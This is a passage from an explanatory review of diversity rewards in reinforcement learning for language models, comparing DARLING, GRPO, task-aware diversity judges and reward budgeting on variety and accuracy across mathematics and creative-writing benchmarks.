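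Classifier errors have the most effect when the responses really are alike. If eight correct responses all use one method but DARLING's classifier wrongly labels one as different, that response gets the +0.75 from the example and the others get −0.11. DARLING then trains the model on this error, in a group that would have given plain GRPO no learning signal.

How often this happens depends on the measure. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) asked eleven annotators whether the two responses in each of 105 pairs differed in a way that would matter to a user. NoveltyBench's classifier had a correlation of 0.60 with the majority's verdict, word overlap 0.63 and embeddings 0.78. Large language models that were told what kind of difference matters for the task, such as the plot of a story or the viewpoint of a piece of advice, had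 correlations between 0.90 and 0.94. The sample is small, and it excludes mathematics because several annotators could not follow the solutions.

Whether there is a loss of variety to fix can depend on how variety is measured. Li and colleagues found that GRPO cut the number of different responses from 5.28 to 2.08. Jain and colleagues also used GRPO, with the same Llama model, reward model and number of prompts from the same source, but judged variety by task. In these preliminary runs, variety did not necessarily collapse and sometimes increased.

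### Prompts that call for one answer

Every method above treats difference as good, but for some prompts it isn't. Jain and colleagues sort prompts into eight types, from factual questions with one correct answer to requests for opinions, and define what counts as a real difference for each. No difference is desirable for the single-answer questions. Two solutions to a mathematics problem count as different if they use different strategies, though they should reach the same result.

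They tested this with prompting, not training, and counted how many different responses they got out of five. The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 4 at a temperature of 1.0. The general instruction asked for a different answer after each response, while the task-specific one also explained what should differ and what should stay the same.

| Type of prompt | Ordinary sampling | General instruction | Task-specific instruction |
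|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 1.28 | 1.60 | 1.08 |
| Mathematics, different strategies | 1.04 | 1.38 | 2.49 |
| Creative writing | 1.47 | 2.98 | 4.62 |

On questions with one correct answer, an average above 1 different answer means that some responses were wrong. The general instruction raised this number somewhat for Claude. It barely changed the number for GPT-4o, which gave 2.19 different answers with the instruction and 2.11 with ordinary sampling. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the model's inability to answer reliably. Jain and colleagues checked accuracy separately and found that the task-specific instructions often maintained and sometimes improved it.

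In a preliminary experiment, Jain and colleagues applied the same idea to training by replacing DARLING's classifier with a task-aware judge. For prompts with one answer, they reversed the weight by multiplying the reward by one minus the diversity term. If seven answers in a group match and one differs, the matching answers each keep 6/7 of their reward and the different one gets nothing. The trained model gave more varied responses where variety was wanted and more uniform ones where it wasn't.

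This reversal favours whatever the model says most often. If the reward comes from a reward model that can't check facts, a popular misconception could get the strongest support. This is a risk on questions like those in TruthfulQA, where Karouzos and colleagues found majority answers less accurate than single ones. The program must also classify each prompt by type. Commercial models did so correctly about 85% of the time, and the two open models about half the time.

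### One attempt and many attempts

Rewarding rare strategies should help most when a model has many attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 72% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts. Raising its success rate to 3% adds two percentage points to its single-attempt accuracy and 26 to its chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts.

The results mostly follow this pattern. The table gives changes relative to GRPO, in percentage points, averaged over four mathematics competitions.

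| Model and diversity reward | One attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, DARLING | +3.5 | +7.6 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base, DARLING | +1.9 | +10.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, four-word sequences | −0.9 | +1.0 |

For the smaller model, DARLING's two gains are about equal, at 15% and 14% of the GRPO score. The larger model's gain is more clearly concentrated in repeated attempts. Hu and colleagues also saw the clearest improvements at about 32 or more attempts. Success within many attempts is useful only if something, such as an answer check, can recognise the correct one. Someone who asks a chatbot for kitchen advice usually reads one response, so the effect on single responses matters more in preference training. DARLING's AlpacaEval result is the best evidence for that effect.

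It is less certain that variety causes the single-attempt gains. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) improved accuracy without comparing responses. Its method gives each prompt a fixed total reward of 1, shared among the correct responses. If only one of eight responses is correct, it gets an advantage of +0.88, but if seven are correct, each gets only +0.02. Problems that the model already solves reliably therefore barely push it further towards its usual solution.

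With this change, GRPO's average accuracy for Qwen3-8B on five benchmarks rose from 59.9% to 66.5%. Three of the benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, but the average rose for all six training methods Jia and colleagues tried, on both models. Policy entropy mostly fell as accuracy rose, meaning the models became less varied token by token. When they instead added an entropy bonus during the first 500 steps, entropy rose, but accuracy after 1,000 steps was no better than without the bonus.

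Cluster weights also reduce the updates from common correct answers. If all the correct responses use one strategy, dividing each reward by the cluster size is nearly the same as splitting a fixed reward among them. Some of the accuracy gains that Hu and colleagues and DARLING report may therefore come from smaller updates on easy problems rather than from new strategies. Comparing cluster weights with reward budgeting on the same model would separate these two effects.
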